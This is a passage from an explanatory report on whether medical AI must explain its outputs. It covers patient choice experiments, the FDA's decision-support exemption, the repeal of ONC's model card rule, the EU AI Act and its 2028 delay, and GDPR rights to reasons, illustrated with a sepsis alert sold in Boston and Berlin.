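| What information does it use about me? | System-level transparency, plus the entries in her own record |
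| Why did you follow its advice, or not? | The doctor's own reasoning |
| Why do I have this and not what my neighbour has? | Findings about her, compared with the alternative |
| Can you explain the AI's advice? | Reasons for the particular output |

Only the last question is directly about the model's reasons. A hospital could answer several of the others in a leaflet, provided the developer has disclosed the information. A patient may even discover a mistaken input this way. Ploug and Holm imagine a patient who hears that a certain test result is important to the system's diagnosis, but knows she never had the test. To notice the error, she needs a list of the system's inputs and access to her own record. The hospital can then correct the entry and run the system again.

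Ploug and Holm argue that a patient who thinks her diagnosis is wrong and that treatment could harm her needs an effective way to contest the diagnosis, which may include a right to a second opinion. They don't specify who should give it. A doctor who hadn't seen the first AI system's output would be a better choice than a second system trained on the same records, which could repeat the mistake. An explanation might help the second doctor decide where to look, but she could examine the patient without one.

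### What patients and the public prefer

Most people would probably say yes if asked whether they would like an explanation, so it is more informative to see what they would give up for one. In a discrete choice experiment, researchers ask people to choose between imaginary services that differ in features such as accuracy, cost and waiting time, then use those choices to estimate how much each feature matters.

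*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of this kind among patients, clinicians and the public, published between 2021 and 2026. Effectiveness mattered most in 17 of the 30 uses of AI compared. Explainability came first in one study, of 300 people in South Africa, and last in another, of 396 patients in China. The South African study did not include effectiveness among the features people could choose, so it can't show that anyone would trade accuracy for an explanation.

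Fewer than half of the studies included explainability, and the choices were hypothetical. The rankings also depend on how widely each feature varies. In one study, accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%, a difference few people would ignore.

Responsibility for the decision mattered most to respondents in two of the surveys that included both effectiveness and explainability. These surveys covered 1,027 people in Denmark and 596 in Singapore. The Singapore survey, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, asked people to imagine going into hospital for diagnosis and treatment, and to choose among three AI systems.

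Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to choose between visits to a clinic where AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph. The table shows by how many percentage points each feature of a visit raised the chance that people would choose it.

| Feature of the visit | Increase |
|---|---|
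| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data, instead of no information about the data | 11.9 |
| Approval by the FDA | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

The survey did not include reasons for the diagnosis among its features, so it can't show how much people would value them compared with the others. It does suggest that people value several things a hospital can provide without giving reasons.

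Patients seem to want explanations more when they don't have to give anything up for them. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries and found that they preferred explainable systems and wanted doctors to lead decisions. The hospitals recruited whoever was available, so the sample may not represent patients in general.

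Some patients give explainability more weight than accuracy. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) cites a survey of dermatology patients in which explainability accounted for 26.6% of their preferences and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. Among patients who had used AI before, the gap was wider, at 29.5% against 16.0%. And 41.6% said they would not rely on a system if neither they nor their doctor could trace how it reached its decisions.

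People who have to choose between accuracy and explanations tend to favour accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues found this in 2022 for high-stakes decisions, including the allocation of scarce treatments, according to Rueda and colleagues. In a British study published in 2021, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues had two citizens' juries of 18 people each consider the question over several days. Between 86% and 92% of the jurors preferred accuracy in healthcare, but most preferred an explanation in areas such as criminal justice.

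One of the juries' medical cases was kidney allocation, where the argument from fair procedure should be strongest. The jurors' answer is understandable, because someone who may one day need a kidney has a better chance of surviving if the service uses the more accurate system. A patient who has just been passed over for a kidney might answer differently. Rueda and colleagues think ethicists should take findings like the juries' as a reason not to overestimate the value of explanations, but they deny that a majority can settle what is fair.

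## What do regulators and the law ask for?

Neither the United States nor the European Union prohibits black boxes in medicine. Most rules for clinical AI require evidence that a system performs well, or documents that describe it. A few give people a right to an explanation of an individual decision, but these rarely apply when software gives advice and a doctor decides.

### The American exemption for decision support

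In the United States, software intended to help diagnose or treat disease generally counts as a medical device. The FDA usually reviews it before sale, most often through the 510(k) comparison with an older device. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support from this system. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on the exemption, lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

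- It does not process medical images, or signals such as those from heart-monitor leads.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or published guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It is intended to let her "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

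Software that looks for cancer on a mammogram is a device because of the condition on images, even if it explains its results clearly. The independent-review condition matters for software that works from health records, such as a program that suggests treatments for kidney failure. If doctors cannot review the basis for its suggestions, the program is a device and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. Once the FDA authorises the program, the company may still sell it as a black box. In 2024, for example, the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, which uses machine learning to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis.

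The law therefore lets some companies avoid FDA review if their software gives reasons for its recommendations. A supporter of validation could accept that opaque software needs more scrutiny, but would object that a readable program, such as a points score with badly chosen points, can reach patients before the FDA has checked its error rate.

### What a doctor needs to review the basis

The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give doctors:

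- its purpose, intended users and intended patients
- its inputs, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain them and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

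Most of this is system-level transparency. Only the patient-specific information changes from one output to the next, and a note that a blood test is missing doesn't explain why the software made its recommendation. But the FDA adds that doctors benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to their patient, for instance by matching her results to the criteria in a guideline.

One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads a woman's medical record, including the report of her latest mammogram but not the image, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its labelling describes its purpose, users and patients. The FDA would still treat it as a device because doctors can't tell exactly which information it uses or which variables most influenced the recommendation. They also don't know whether the developers kept the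 validation data separate from the development data, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity, so they can't judge whether the results apply to their own patients.

The company could fix the first two problems by publishing a better document, but it would need something like a feature attribution to fix the last one. The guidance includes AI among the approaches a company might summarise, and it applies regardless of the software's complexity, so a neural network could in principle qualify for the exemption. But the law firm Covington points out that the FDA does not directly address how AI products could meet the conditions.

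This leaves open whether a list of SHAP scores would be enough. The strict and lenient sepsis alarms described earlier had identical SHAP scores, so a doctor who saw the scores would know which variables mattered most but not what rule the alarm followed. If the FDA accepted such scores for less urgent software, a company could avoid review by adding an explanation that doesn't let anyone check the output.

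The exemption is also based on the assumption that doctors who can review the basis for advice will not rely too heavily on that advice. The experiments with clinicians give little support for this. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, for example, clinicians who saw explanations did only slightly better with a biased model than those who didn't. The model read images, so it could not have qualified for the exemption, but the result is a reason to test the assumption before relying on it. The FDA says only that developers may need to do usability testing in some cases.

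### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace a stricter version from 2022, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation or a risk score. In 2022 the FDA treated such software as a device. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that the agency still thinks a single specific recommendation falls outside the exemption. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It could withdraw this concession without a change in the law.

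A program that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test does not need FDA review. It would need review if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, or if it also used genetic variants with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA does not specify how far in the future the predicted event must be for a program to avoid review. Covington adds that the agency does not define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

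The FDA still treats software for urgent decisions as a device, but now justifies this mainly by the independent-review condition. A doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more likely to rely on it too much, a tendency the FDA calls automation bias.

The new guidance also suggests that companies can disclose less detail. They may summarise their general approach at a level that suits the user, and should avoid overloading doctors with information. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, but they question whether the FDA has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a poorly validated risk score can harm patients. Their concern seems justified, because more risk scores can now skip FDA review and doctors may receive less information to judge them by.

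### The model card rule and its repeal

In a separate American rule in December 2023, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) added a system-level transparency requirement to a certification programme for health-record software. The programme is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare schemes. According to ONC's parent department, HHS (2023), certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals.

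From January 2025, certified software that included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to offer its users what officials call a "model card". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 required items, including who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, and how the developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also includes among the required items the uses for which the tool is not intended. The one-page sheet imagined earlier for the ward's sepsis model resembles this card. The rule didn't require reasons for individual outputs. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the rule covered only tools that developers supplied as part of certified software, so it didn't apply to a model that a hospital had built for itself.

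In December 2025 ONC proposed abolishing the model card in a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5. It released the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 26 October 2026. GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the main effective date as 28 December 2026. ONC had planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria but removed only 14, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The final rule still abolishes the model card. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ONC also dropped the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools and keep the information up to date.

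In the proposal, ONC wrote that it had "no publicly available evidence" that the requirement had improved patient care, for instance by leading hospitals to remove untested algorithms (quoted in Healthcare Dive, 2025). According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC added in the final rule that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms fell under the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

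The lack of evidence is a weak reason to drop the requirement, which had applied for less than a year when ONC published the proposal. Hospitals also seldom announce that they have decided against buying a poor tool. ONC is probably right that few doctors read the cards on a busy ward. But Nonalgorithmic, like some commenters on the proposal, argues that the main readers were the hospital teams that choose tools and check their safety. These teams could ask for a card before a tool went live, and later compare the developer's claims with the tool's performance. They can still demand the same information in a contract, though a small hospital may find it harder to insist than a large one.

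Relying on the FDA leaves a gap because decision support that meets the four conditions is exempt from device review. Its makers have some incentive to publish similar information, since it helps them meet the independent-review condition, but they don't need the FDA's approval first. The discrimination rule requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age. HIMSS lists the use of demographic data among the items on the model card, so abolishing the card makes this harder.

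### The European AI Act

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation applies to medical devices whatever technology they use. A manufacturer must show through a clinical evaluation that its device is safe and performs as intended. For most software, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence before the device goes on sale.

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that must be assessed by a notified body. This covers most medical AI, including decision support. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a recently narrowed definition of "safety component" that excludes features that only assist users or optimise performance, unless their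 failure would endanger people. This change does not affect a sepsis alert, because the alert is itself the device.

Article 13 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A manufacturer could argue that a risk figure is interpretable if doctors know what it means and how often it is right. A stricter reading would require some account of how the system reached the figure. The article does not name any method of explanation, so the text alone doesn't settle which reading is correct.

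Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. A doctor can override a sepsis flag without knowing why it appeared, but she may then have little idea when to do so. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. All three articles will apply to high-risk medical devices.

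Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can demand a clear and meaningful explanation if she thinks the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

But the right applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Most medical devices fall outside Article 86 because they are classified as high-risk by a different route. Annex III does list systems that assess emergency calls or triage emergency patients, and systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for healthcare services. A model like the one used to analyse emergency calls in Copenhagen could qualify. Even then, a hospital or dispatch centre might be able to explain the system's role and its own decision without explaining the model's calculation.

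### The delay to 2028

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026 the EU published an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, that postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the new starting date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028, a year later than before. For the systems in Annex III, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Taylor Wessing says the dates were delayed because technical standards, guidance and checking arrangements were not ready.

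The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed. Patients may therefore get little use out of Article 86 before December 2027.

Some products will have longer to comply. A manufacturer that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the starting date can keep selling that system without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A sepsis alert that went on sale in 2027 could therefore avoid Articles 13 and 14 for years. This gives its manufacturer a reason to put off improvements, even though an unchanged model may become less accurate as hospitals and patients change.

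Industry groups wanted device law alone to govern medical AI. The amendment made that change for machinery but not for medical devices, so manufacturers of medical AI will have to comply with both laws. Taylor Wessing adds that the European Commission will be able to limit duties in the AI Act that duplicate device law. In December 2025, the Commission had separately proposed, in COM(2025) 1023, that the AI Act apply to medical devices only to a limited extent. That proposal was still pending when negotiators agreed on the amendment in May 2026. If the proposal becomes law, Articles 13 and 14 may never fully apply to medical devices.

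### Data protection and automated decisions

The strongest European right to reasons comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. When an organisation makes such a decision about someone, Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". American federal law has no general equivalent.

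The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment found the customer's credit too poor. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach that result. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. A company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

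For a sepsis model, such an explanation might read, "Your estimated risk was 40%. With a normal lactate, it would have been 15%." (These figures are invented.) A hospital can produce this from a black box by rerunning it with a different lactate value, so even this right does not require an inherently interpretable model. It does seem to require that the explanation be faithful to the model, because the court asked for the principles actually applied, and a post hoc explanation that misdescribes the model would not provide them.

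These provisions usually don't cover clinical advice because they apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A doctor who receives a sepsis flag, examines the patient and makes up her own mind has not made such a decision. An autonomous system that grades photographs for diabetic retinopathy could well be covered if it tells patients with a clear result to come back in a year and no person looks at the photograph. Because the system uses health data, the clinic would then normally need the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

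Article 22 may still apply to a decision that a doctor has signed. Guidelines from European data-protection authorities require meaningful human involvement, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. If a hospital's doctors followed every flag from a model without examining the patient, a patient might argue that the model had made the decision. But the ruling concerned credit, and it is uncertain whether a court would extend it to clinical advice.

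A hospital could defend itself with records of how often its staff overrode the model. Nonalgorithmic reports similar figures from an American Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments before patients receive them. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests and human review raised that to 84%, so the reviewers reversed more than half of the software's refusals. An override rate near zero would be much harder to present as evidence of meaningful human involvement, although it could mean that the system was usually right.

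When a doctor makes the decision, patients still have other rights under the GDPR. They can obtain a copy of their personal data and have mistakes corrected. Ploug and Holm imagine a patient whose diagnosis relied on a test she never had. She could use these rights to find the false entry and have it removed without an explanation of the model.

### One sepsis alert in Boston and Berlin

Suppose a company sells the same sepsis alert to hospitals in Boston and Berlin. A neural network calculates each patient's risk from routine measurements and blood results in the record, then alerts a doctor, who decides what to do.

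In Boston the alert is a medical device. The FDA's examples of devices include nearly identical software, which analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm. Such software falls outside the exemption because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. Replacing the neural network with a points score would not change this classification, because the doctor would still have to act quickly.

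In Berlin, the sepsis alert is also a medical device. EU law divides medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of rising risk. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or above, and a sepsis alert is likely to be above IIa because a wrong decision could kill the patient. It therefore needs to be assessed by a notified body, and that requirement also makes it high-risk under the AI Act.

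| Rule | Does it apply to the alert? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Yes | Evidence of performance |
| US model card rule | Until 28 December 2026, if the alert is part of certified software | System-level transparency |
| EU device law | Yes | Evidence of performance |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | From 2 August 2028, unless the alert was already on the market | System-level transparency, output that users can interpret, and human oversight |
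| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably not on a surgical ward | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Not if the doctor really makes the decision | Meaningful information about the logic |

The answers for Berlin could change if the hospital used the alert differently. If it used the model to decide which emergency department patients a doctor sees first, the model might count as a triage system under Annex III, so patients could invoke Article 86. If it let the model order antibiotics without a doctor's approval, patients could probably demand an explanation under the GDPR as well.
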